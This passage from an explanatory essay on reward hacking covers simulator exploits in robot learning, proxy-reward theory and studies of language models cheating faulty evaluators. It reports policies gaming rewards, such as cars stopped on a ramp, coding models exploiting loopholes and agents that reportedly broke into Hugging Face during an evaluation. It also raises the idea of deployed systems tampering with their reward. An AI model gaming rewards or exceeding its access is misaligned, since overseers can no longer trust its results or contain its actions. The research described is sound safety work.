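The scoring also favoured sliding. Kadian and colleagues' main measure, SPL, gives a successful robot more credit for a shorter path. Habitat measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through a wall. A simulated robot that slid around an obstacle could therefore record a shorter path than any real robot could take.

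Kadian and colleagues trained nine models, each for 500 million steps, with different camera inputs and simulator settings. They then scanned a laboratory containing cardboard obstacles and ran every model in both the scan and the real room, from the same starting points. The 405 runs on the robot took about 40 hours.

Turning sliding off, with nothing else changed, raised the correlation between simulated and real success across the nine models from 0.18 to 0.844. With sliding on, all but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, so the simulated success rate could hardly distinguish good models from bad ones. SPL varied more, and its correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875. The number of pairs of models that the simulator ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from nine to five out of 36.

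With only nine models, the approximate 95% intervals are wide, running from −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18 and from 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. The researchers also used the same nine models to choose the second setting as the best of 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise. That choice introduces its own optimisation bias, so a new set of models might show a somewhat lower correlation.

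The individual scores give a more complicated picture of what the exploit cost. Averaging Kadian and colleagues' SPL figures by how the models trained gives:

| Where they measured SPL | Three models trained with sliding | Six models trained without sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned laboratory, sliding on | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Scanned laboratory, sliding off | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Real laboratory | 0.61 | 0.55 |

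Sliding raised the scores of both groups, so a policy's simulated score can be too high even if the policy never learned to use the error. Scores rose more for the models trained with sliding, as one would expect if they had learned to rely on it. In scans of furnished buildings, turning sliding off also lowered these models' scores more, by 0.27 on average compared with 0.17 for the models trained without it.

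Yet the models trained with sliding did slightly better in the real laboratory, so they could apparently reach many goals without it. A robot that depends on sliding to get round an obstacle will still get stuck, and Kadian and colleagues write that policies that slide "fail disastrously" in the real world. The comparison isn't a clean test of sliding, because the other six models also trained with simulated motor noise. The researchers suspect that this noise didn't match the real robot, so it may have held those models back.

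Papers on newer simulators report closer agreement with reality. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.96 between success in its simulated picking tasks and in 752 real ones. The agreement is less certain for opening and closing objects. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general manipulation and 0.74 across all its tasks.

The policy tested in *X2Real* learned from real demonstrations and never trained in the simulator, so it could not have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. A simulator could rank such policies accurately and still overrate one that trained inside it for millions of episodes. A policy can also behave differently in simulation and on a real robot even when its success rates are similar. The *X2Real* policy put a spoon into a bowl in all of its real attempts and 80% of its simulated ones, but it did so in different ways.

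### Selecting for transfer as well as performance

A search can try to avoid exploits by looking for more than a high score. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux proposed this for evolved robots. Their transferability approach, as Collins and colleagues describe it, optimises both a controller's simulated performance and how well it should transfer to the robot.

Testing every controller on the robot would defeat the purpose of simulation, so the approach uses a second, much simpler model to predict how well each controller will transfer. The researchers fit this model to controllers they have already run on the robot. Suppose one gait reaches 1 m/s in simulation but resembles gaits that barely moved the real robot, while another reaches only 0.6 m/s but resembles gaits that transferred well. A search for both speed and predicted transferability keeps both gaits, so the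 designer can try the slower one, which a search for speed alone would discard.

Mouret and colleagues later suggested training an algorithm to learn the simulator's limits and predict how accurately it would simulate a new controller. Collins and colleagues report that this improved the controllers, but that both methods have drawbacks, because the search avoids whatever the simulator can't predict well and needs data from the particular robot. If transferability means close agreement between simulation and reality, the search will also avoid gaits that work better on the robot than in simulation. The predicted transferability is also only an estimate, so a strong search could find controllers for which it is too high.

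### Noise and random variation

An approach that takes less effort is to make the simulator's errors harder to rely on. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi and colleagues added noise to the simulated sensors of evolved robots. Collins and colleagues trace the term "reality gap" to this work and describe the noise as a way to make controllers less likely to rely on artefacts of the simulation. An exploit that requires a foot to land within a millimetre of the right place will usually fail if the sensed position is off by a centimetre.

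Noise does little to prevent an exploit that works over a wide range of positions, such as sliding along a wall. Too much noise can make a task unlearnable, as in the learned version of Doom at high temperatures.

Domain randomisation varies the simulator itself, typically by drawing new masses, friction coefficients and motor strengths for each episode. Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, tested it with three small robots that act as fingers and push a cylinder along a moving target path. The cylinder weighed 0.34 kg. They trained one policy with the correct mass, one with a mass of 0.4 kg, and one with random masses centred on the wrong value, then ran each policy ten times on the hardware:

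| Mass in the training simulator | Average distance from the target on the robot |
|---|---|
| 0.34 kg (correct) | 2.33 cm |
| 0.40 kg (wrong) | 3.40 cm |
| Random, mean 0.40 kg, standard deviation 0.03 kg | 2.52 cm |

Randomly varying the mass during training recovered about four-fifths of the performance lost by training with the wrong mass. The resulting policy did nearly as well as the one trained with the correct mass, even though only about one training mass in 40 was as light as the real cylinder.

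But the true mass did lie within the range of variation, two standard deviations from its centre. Randomisation can't be expected to remove an error that every variant shares. Suppose a simulator's error for a given policy is the sum of a shared part, with standard deviation *s*, and a part that varies independently from variant to variant, also with standard deviation *s*. Averaging over *n* variants leaves an error with standard deviation

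*s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

With one simulator variant, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good policies scores about 3.5*s* too high. With infinitely many variants, it still scores 2.5*s* too high, because averaging over the variants removes only the error that differs between them.

For example, if the program places the toaster somewhere new in every episode, the faulty joint moves with it, and pushing on the bottom still opens the toaster. Changing the robot's weight or the floor's friction also wouldn't have stopped Habitat's robots from sliding, because a rule in the program moved them along the wall.

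Muratore and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, because they assume that the real robot is another draw from the distribution that supplied the training simulators. If it isn't, good performance in those simulators doesn't guarantee good performance on the robot.

A designer can sometimes vary an error that would otherwise be the same in every training episode. If sliding were disabled in half of the episodes, a policy that depended on it would get stuck in those. Varying the time step would change how much energy a foot gains by sinking into the floor. But the designer has to suspect the error first, and could then usually correct it directly.

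A policy trained with wider variation may also do less well in the correct simulator, because it must cope with many others. Lowrey and colleagues' randomised policy was slightly worse than the one trained on the correct mass.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

A designer can also try to reduce the simulator's errors instead of covering them with variation. Lowrey and colleagues recorded their robots moving freely and touching, pushing and sliding the cylinder. They then searched for the friction, damping, contact softness and other parameters that best explained the recorded motor torques and sensor readings. Afterwards, the simulated forces closely matched the measured ones, particularly when the fingers weren't touching anything, but the softness of the contacts was still inaccurate. The best policy still worked on hardware, so a remaining simulator error doesn't necessarily prevent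 a policy from transferring.

A simulator can be fitted to the shape of a real object as well as to numerical parameters. Li and colleagues, who reported the toaster trick, trained one policy on a scan of a real drawer and another on four different drawers from a public collection. On the real drawer, the policy trained on the scan succeeded 90% of the time and the other 10%. Four drawers are too few for a fair test of randomisation, but the result shows how much an accurate model of one object can help.

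A simulator fitted to recordings of a real robot is reliable only for the kinds of movement in those recordings. Sims's simulator could have closely matched recordings of slow swimmers and still have given energy to fast ones. Training will produce movements that nobody recorded, so the designer may have to record the new policy on the robot and fit the simulator again, as in Seo and colleagues' cycle of training and correction.

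Li and colleagues used the same default masses and friction for every object instead of fitting them. They relied on 15 demonstrations to keep the policy close to behaviour that works in reality. With demonstrations, success in simulation rose from almost nothing to between 81% and 96% in four of the five tasks. Part of this benefit came from easier exploration, so the figures don't measure how many exploits the demonstrations prevented.

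### Checking in a second simulator

Running controllers in a second physics engine is a way to check for exploits without a robot. Collins and colleagues describe how Eaton and colleagues evolved behaviour for a small humanoid robot, the Nao, in the simulator V-Rep. They then ran the successful controllers in another simulator, Webots, to remove those that exploited unrealistic situations. The remaining controllers did better on the real robot, though a person first made a small correction to an instability.

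The value of this check depends on how similar the two simulators' errors are. Suppose both have normally distributed errors of the same size, and the first simulator's score for the best of 10,000 policies is 3.9*s* too high. If the errors are independent, the second simulator's score for that policy is right on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score is still too high by about half as much, or 1.9*s*.

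Different engines do share errors. Collins and colleagues told a real Kinova arm to turn one joint by 100 degrees and gave the same command in several engines. Only the real arm reached exactly 100 degrees. They used the manufacturer's model of the arm in every engine and left most settings at their defaults, so the shared error may have come more from the set-up than from the engines' equations. A designer who copies one robot model into two engines risks the same kind of shared error. Agreement between the engines is then weak evidence about the real robot, but a policy that works in only one of them is still suspect.

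### Limits on what the policy can command

Limits on a policy's commands can rule out some exploits. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1, the policy sends 50 a second, and each can differ from the last by at most 0.2. A full reversal then takes ten commands, so a shaking joint can complete at most 2.5 full-range cycles a second. It can still shake 25 times a second, but only within a range of 0.2, such as −0.1 to 0.1.

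A hard limit is stricter than the smoothness penalties in many walking rewards, because a policy can still learn to shake if shaking adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. A torque limit also prevents the simulated robot from using force that the real motor can't supply. The designer should apply both limits during training as well as on the robot. If they apply only on the robot, its motors will respond to the policy's commands differently from the simulated ones.

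Such limits only stop exploits that need fast or forceful commands, and a robot can slide along a wall using ordinary ones. The limits can also prevent useful behaviour, since a robot recovering from a push may have to reverse a motor quickly. Li and colleagues kept their arm's movements relatively slow to reduce the difference between simulated and real dynamics, and they note that tasks requiring faster control remain to be studied.

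### Learning which contacts are real

Assembly depends heavily on a few small contacts that general measures may miss. In *IndustReal*, Tang and colleagues filtered out episodes in which simulated parts overlapped deeply. *ConCent* (Kim, Saito and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one real demonstration to determine which contacts a policy should make.

The method represents each object as several hundred small spheres and replays the demonstrated robot movements in simulation. If the simulated object moves differently from the real one, a search shifts the spheres near the contact until the motions agree better. The method then replays the demonstration again and records which parts touch, and in what order. This sequence defines the reward. At each stage, the reward rises as the parts that should touch get closer together. It is set by the pair that is furthest apart, so improving one contact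 can't make up for neglecting another. Further terms penalise large actions, fast joint movements and unnecessary disturbance of the objects.

The test was to push a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole on a real robot. Kim and colleagues used the same policy for picking up and aligning the block each time and compared only the insertion:

| Training method | Successful insertions on the robot |
|---|---|
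| Corrected shapes and contact reward | 16 of 20 |
| Corrected shapes and hand-written reward | 10 of 20 |
| Original shapes and contact reward | 4 of 20 |
| Original shapes and hand-written reward | 6 of 20 |

The full method clearly beat the version with neither improvement. The evidence for the contact reward alone is weaker, because a gap as large as the one between the top two methods would arise about one time in ten even if they were equally good. With the original shapes, the contact reward didn't help at all. A reward for particular contacts is of little use if the simulated contacts are in the wrong places.

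The correction also left much of the position error in place. When Kim and colleagues replayed the demonstration, the simulated block was on average 13.1 mm from its real position before the correction and 9.1 mm after it, which is still several times the clearance of the hole. The policy succeeded anyway, perhaps because success depended on the block's position relative to the hole rather than its position in the room.

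Kim and colleagues attribute the other methods' failures to drift into unrealistic contact. That fits their video frames, in which a badly placed contact knocks the block askew and jams it against the rim. But an ordinary inaccuracy in the simulator would also produce a low success rate on the robot. Comparing the policies' scores before and after a correction to the simulated contacts, as in the Habitat study, would help to separate the two explanations.

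The method can itself be exploited. To save computing time, it gives full collision physics only to spheres that touched something in the demonstration. The other spheres exert no force, so the policy can push them into objects. This incurs a penalty, and the program ends the episode if the overlap becomes severe, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter shallower overlap. Because the reward favours the demonstrated contacts, training would also discourage unexpected but valid solutions, such as pushing a can that the demonstrator had lifted.

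### Repairing the policy by hand

Turning objects between a robot hand's fingers remains difficult even after randomisation. In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a five-fingered hand in simulators with varied object properties, motor settings and noise. On the real hand, these policies flipped an object in only 7 of 50 attempts. When turning a screwdriver, they completed 26% of a full rotation on average.

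The researchers noticed that the fingers still moved together sensibly and that most failures were local. A finger let go too late or too early, for example, or pressed too lightly. They therefore kept the simulated policy and corrected individual fingers:

1. The policy runs on the real hand while a person watches. If a finger goes wrong, the person selects it with a keyboard, which makes that finger soft enough to move by hand. The policy continues to control the others.
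2. Sensors record the position of every joint and the force at each fingertip.
3. A program converts the corrected finger's movements into new target positions. It sets each target slightly beyond the measured position, by an amount that depends on the force, so that the finger will press on the object and not merely touch it.
4. A new policy learns to copy the successful attempts, including the parts that needed no correction. It can also sense fingertip forces, which the original policy couldn't.

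The new policies flipped an object in 43 of 50 attempts and completed 95.3% of the screwdriver rotation. For one of the flipped objects, the 30 recorded attempts included just 2.4 minutes of human guidance, all of it on the thumb. The 2.4 minutes exclude failed attempts and the time spent resetting the object.

Touch accounts for some of the improvement. In a smaller test with ten attempts per version, a policy that learned only the corrected movements succeeded four times. Adding the sense of touch raised this to six, and the full method succeeded nine times. With so few attempts, the size of each improvement is uncertain.

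These results show that a randomised policy can fail on hardware most of the time and still have most of the required skill, but not that the original policies were exploiting the simulator. If a policy had flipped the object in simulation only by sinking its fingers into it, correcting the thumb would probably not have been enough, because the other fingers' movements would not have worked on hardware either.

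The repair also narrows what the policy can do. One simulated policy handled every object in its task, but the researchers trained a separate corrected policy for each of the five objects. They warn that copying a few real attempts may lose some of the flexibility the original policy gained from simulation.

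## What the cases show about proxy rewards

People often cite cases like the flipped brick and the vibrating soft robots in support of a general argument about training on stand-ins:

1. Every reward and simulator that a designer can write departs somewhere from what the designer wants.
2. Strong optimisation finds the departures.
3. Stronger optimisers find more of them.
4. The same happens outside simulators.

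The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

### How closely a proxy has to match

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the programmed reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot must pick a fixed set of rooms, this reward is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

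Even the two-room reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 from the code and is worth 1 to the owner. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 from the code but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

The same thing happens in general because a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. Unless two rewards rank all policies identically, some small change in these frequencies will usually raise one return and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies allows small changes to every action probability, two rewards are unhackable on it only if they rank its policies the same way or one gives them all the same score. Potential-based shaping meets this condition, but few other simplifications do. Restricting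 the set to policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because their action probabilities can also change slightly.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a matching result for simulators. If two models of the physics don't rank all policies identically, and each gives some policies higher returns than others, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper also calculates how accurate a simulator must be to rule out large reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designer will tolerate reversals of up to 10% of the maximum return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, which corresponds to planning about ten steps ahead, the simulator's probabilities for the next state may be wrong by at most about 1.2%. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.11%.

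This guarantee is of little use for an ordinary physics engine. If a deterministic engine places a robot's foot a micrometre from its true position, it assigns probability 1 to a state whose true probability is 0. Its error by this measure is 100%, although the mistake may be harmless. Both sets of theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions, but a robot's joints move continuously.

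The theorems show that a proxy which departs from the goal will usually misrank some pair of policies. They don't prove that every proxy departs from the goal. For the reaching task, getting the gripper within 5 cm of the target may be all the designer wants. Even when a proxy does depart from the goal, the pair it misranks may not matter. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it does no harm that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so.

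### A proxy that works until behaviour changes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a less strict definition. In their definition, a reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

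Suppose the goal is to hold a brick, and the code pays 1 whenever the brick's underside is high enough. The base policy spends 60% of its time with the brick upright on the table, 38% holding it and 2% with it upside down on the table after a fumble. The two rewards disagree only during that 2%, so their correlation *r* is 0.96. Now compare two policies that both earn the maximum from the code:

| | Base policy | Always holds the brick | Leaves the brick upside down |
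|---|---|---|---|
| Average coded reward | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Average true reward | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum true reward guaranteed by the theorem | – | 0.82 | about 0 |

The last row comes from a bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of states and actions differs from the base policy's. It is 1/0.38 − 1, or about 1.6, for holding the brick, and 1/0.02 − 1 = 49 for leaving it upside down. Training that subtracts a penalty based on χ² from the coded reward would therefore favour holding the brick, even though the coded reward is the same for both.

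The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this penalty can fail over a long episode. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes any single action, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all five tasks tested. In a traffic task, the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Human-like driving scored −2,280 on the true reward, the policy trained on speed alone scored −57,380, and the best policy trained with a χ² penalty on states and actions scored −1,150. These results use the best penalty size for each method, which is hard to identify without measuring the true reward.

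The definition suits robots that start from a competent policy, but a robot that starts with random movements has no such baseline. If it never stacks a brick, the true reward is always 0, so nothing can correlate with it, and flipping the brick is no worse than the robot's earlier behavior. The definition can also miss a harmful side effect. When Luo and colleagues trained an arm on a faulty learned reward, it opened both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often than before. If the true reward counts only openings of the right drawer, training raised that reward.

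### Whether training finds the faults

To test whether optimisation finds places where a proxy reward departs from the intended goal, Opryshko and colleagues planted false bonuses in three simulated robot tasks. One was the HalfCheetah bonus for running fast with a low front end. In Reacher, a simulated arm received a one-off reward of 50 for staying in a small hidden region for 15 consecutive frames. In Ant, a four-legged robot earned a bonus for moving forward fast while hitting the ground hard, to imitate a saturated motion sensor. Random movement was unlikely to trigger any of these bonuses, but an ordinary learner came to exploit all three.

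However, planted loopholes aren't a fair sample of the mistakes designers make, and a different learner, developed by Opryshko and colleagues, avoided them. It checks any experience whose reward is surprising. It predicts the policies that would result with and without learning from that experience, scores both using its current estimate of return, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The trained policies performed about as well as ones trained on the true reward. The method first needs experience without exploits, which random movement provided in these tasks.

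*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers an explanation of why a proxy often works at first and then fails. The possible policies form a region with edges. Far from an edge, a change that raises the proxy can also raise the true reward. Once training reaches an edge, it can only move along it, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. A walking robot, for instance, may get faster and more upright until it can't improve both at once. If the reward overweights speed, further training will then make the robot faster but less upright. The paper finds that this reversal doesn't always happen, and that it is less common when the proxy is close to the true reward and more likely under stronger optimisation.

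### What happened as agents became more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of whether stronger optimisers exploit faulty rewards more. They built nine such rewards across four simulated settings, none of which was a conventional robot task. The agents controlled some of the cars in traffic, chose restrictions during a COVID epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

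They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied three other things, each in one setting:

| What they increased | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Riverraid | True reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell |
| Precision of the car's acceleration | Traffic | Proxy stayed about the same; true reward fell |
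| Amount of random infection testing | COVID | Proxy stayed about the same; true reward fell slightly |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it fell abruptly as the networks grew. The clearest example was a highway merge, where the goal was again a short commute but the reward was based on average speed. Smaller networks slowed the other traffic a little and let the controlled cars merge. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down. The stopped cars never reached their destinations.

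A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have seen little warning of this. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they report had, on at least one task, less than a 60% chance of rating a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

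The results depend partly on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, for a patient who couldn't afford the safest option. The larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed the goals in the same kind of task, making health the true reward and including the cost of insulin in the proxy. In either version, a fall in true reward shows that the two goals conflict, but whether it counts as a failure depends on which goal the designer chose as the true reward.

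The other four rewards caused no such harm, although Pan and colleagues had deliberately made them faulty. In one version of Riverraid, the agent earned reward for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised the score. But some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while time kept running.

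### Later evidence on stronger optimisers

Later results from language models are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models of different sizes in an environment with a faulty evaluator. A model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated in 8% of cases, while models with 7 to 8 billion cheated in 45% to 50%. This increase resembles the thresholds Pan and colleagues found.

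*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding models. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the tests they could see, but the strong models' scores dropped less on hidden tests, though they always dropped somewhat. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, but the lowest rate was still 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward design.

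These results are compatible because a stronger model is better at both the exploit and the intended task. If the exploit earns more reward than doing the task properly, as stopping on the ramp did, better optimisation should lead towards the exploit. If the proper solution earns at least as much, a stronger model needs the exploit less. The flipped brick is probably an example of the second case, because a finished stack would have earned more. The claim that stronger optimisers find more faults is therefore best limited to cases where the exploit earns more than the intended behaviour.

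The evidence from simulated robots is mostly isolated examples. Skalse and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment by Zhang and others in which HalfCheetah learned to cartwheel through better optimisation. The cartwheeling policy scored so much higher than earlier policies that it broke the simulator. None of the robot studies discussed so far both varies capability as systematically as Pan and colleagues did and measures the intended outcome.

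### A bug or a false assumption

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator exploits matter even if they end when the robot leaves the simulator, because the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction. The designer left out or misjudged some detail of the world, and the agent made use of the mistake. In their hypothetical example, designers of a system that directs real traffic assume that its software has no security flaws, and a capable agent finds one.

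One reply is that a bug in a physics engine is local, so a programmer can patch it. The robot cases partly support this. After Sims corrected his simulator, his creatures found ways of moving that obeyed physics, and the robots in *NERO* stopped climbing walls once the developers fixed the game engine. A real floor also doesn't add energy to a robot, as a simulated one can when the time step is too long.

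Many of the faults in these cases were deliberate simplifications. Habitat's developers programmed the simulator to let robots slide along walls, and designers choose long time steps to save computing time. A designer may keep such a simplification even after learning that robots exploit it. Fixing the physics engine also doesn't correct a faulty reward.

Krakovna and colleagues' description captures what the cases have in common, but it is so broad that it fits almost any false assumption, and it can't be used to predict which assumptions will fail or how often. A robot trained on hardware gets far less practice than a simulated one, so it may never discover an exploit that takes millions of attempts to find. This protection is weaker if the robot has already learned a reward exploit in simulation.

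The real world can also allow exploits that simulators prevent. Krakovna and colleagues note that a policy inside a sealed simulator can't change its own reward, but a deployed system might be able to alter the computer that stores the reward or influence the people who provide it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites the incident to illustrate how hard it is to fix every loophole in advance. It is also a real example of Krakovna and colleagues' concern about flawed software. However, those agents could use computer networks, while a walking policy controls only joint motors.

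### Robots and coding tests

Deng and colleagues also measured how exploits spread when language models learn to solve programming problems. They did 325 training runs with two model sizes, two known loopholes in the scoring, and 33 training recipes that varied things like the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each. For each run, they recorded when the share of attempts using a loophole first reached half.

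A model that cheated more before training didn't necessarily reach that point sooner. More attempts per problem made it happen sooner, and putting easy problems before hard ones made cheating worse. Chance also mattered. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the typical timing in five others, the prediction was off by about 24% on average.

As with robots, a rare behaviour can spread quickly once training rewards it, and the training set-up affects whether it does. The robot arm in Popov and colleagues' study learned very different behaviour depending on where its episodes began, even though the brick task stayed the same.

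Coding models also differ from these robots in important ways. They can sometimes interfere with the code that evaluates them, as Deng and colleagues note, whereas the robots in these cases earned false rewards through movement. A language model also begins with skills learned from a large amount of text, while many simulated robots start with random movements. Finally, a detector can automatically count the use of a known loophole in millions of programs, but bad gaits or grips are harder to count this way because that requires a measure of what the designer wanted.

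### What the catalogues can't count

Most of the well-known robot cases come from collections of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions by researchers. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples from existing lists and new contributions. Researchers are more likely to submit a robot that somersaults than one that learned to walk as planned, and neither collection records how many training runs went well.

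Readers can't infer much about how often exploits occur from the size of a catalogue without knowing how many reward designs researchers tried. Suppose researchers report one exploit in ten, so that 60 reports represent 600 exploits. The share of designs that led to an exploit would be 60% if they had tried 1,000 designs, but 0.6% if they had tried 100,000.

The catalogues are still good evidence that exploits are possible and don't depend on one algorithm. Evolutionary search produced exploits in the 1990s, and reinforcement learning has produced similar ones since. A single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a certain kind of reward or simulator can't be exploited.

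Few studies measure how often reward hacking occurs. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) comes closer to doing so than the catalogues. The study used automatic detectors to look for six categories of reward hacking in 15,247 training episodes, covering five algorithms and 15 environments. Hacking depended on how often agents received rewards and how well those rewards matched the true objective, and countermeasures reduced its frequency by up to 54.6% in controlled tests. But the study combines Atari games, MuJoCo robots and custom tasks, so an overall rate from it would not be specific to robots. It also counts episodes, and a single faulty reward can affect thousands of them.

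*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures in language models, warns against pooling different kinds of exploit into one rate because they work in different ways. The same caution applies to robots, since a designer who saw only a combined rate for flipped bricks and vibrating soft robots wouldn't know whether to check the reward or the physics.

The more informative robot figures come from single tasks, such as how often Luo and colleagues' arm opened the wrong drawer, or how many of the high-scoring humanoid policies raters judged unnatural. These are rates with known denominators, but neither generalizes to robot learning as a whole. The researchers studied the drawer task because they suspected a fault there, and the humanoid benchmark did not reward a natural gait.

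For learned rewards, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of models that judge robot behaviour, finds that developers report their own models' resistance to hacking. It proposes a common procedure in which a panel of other judges scores the policy at regular points during training. If the score from the judge used in training keeps rising and the panel's scores don't, the policy is probably exploiting that judge. But the panel would miss any fault its members share. Robometer and RoboReward, for example, both gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer.
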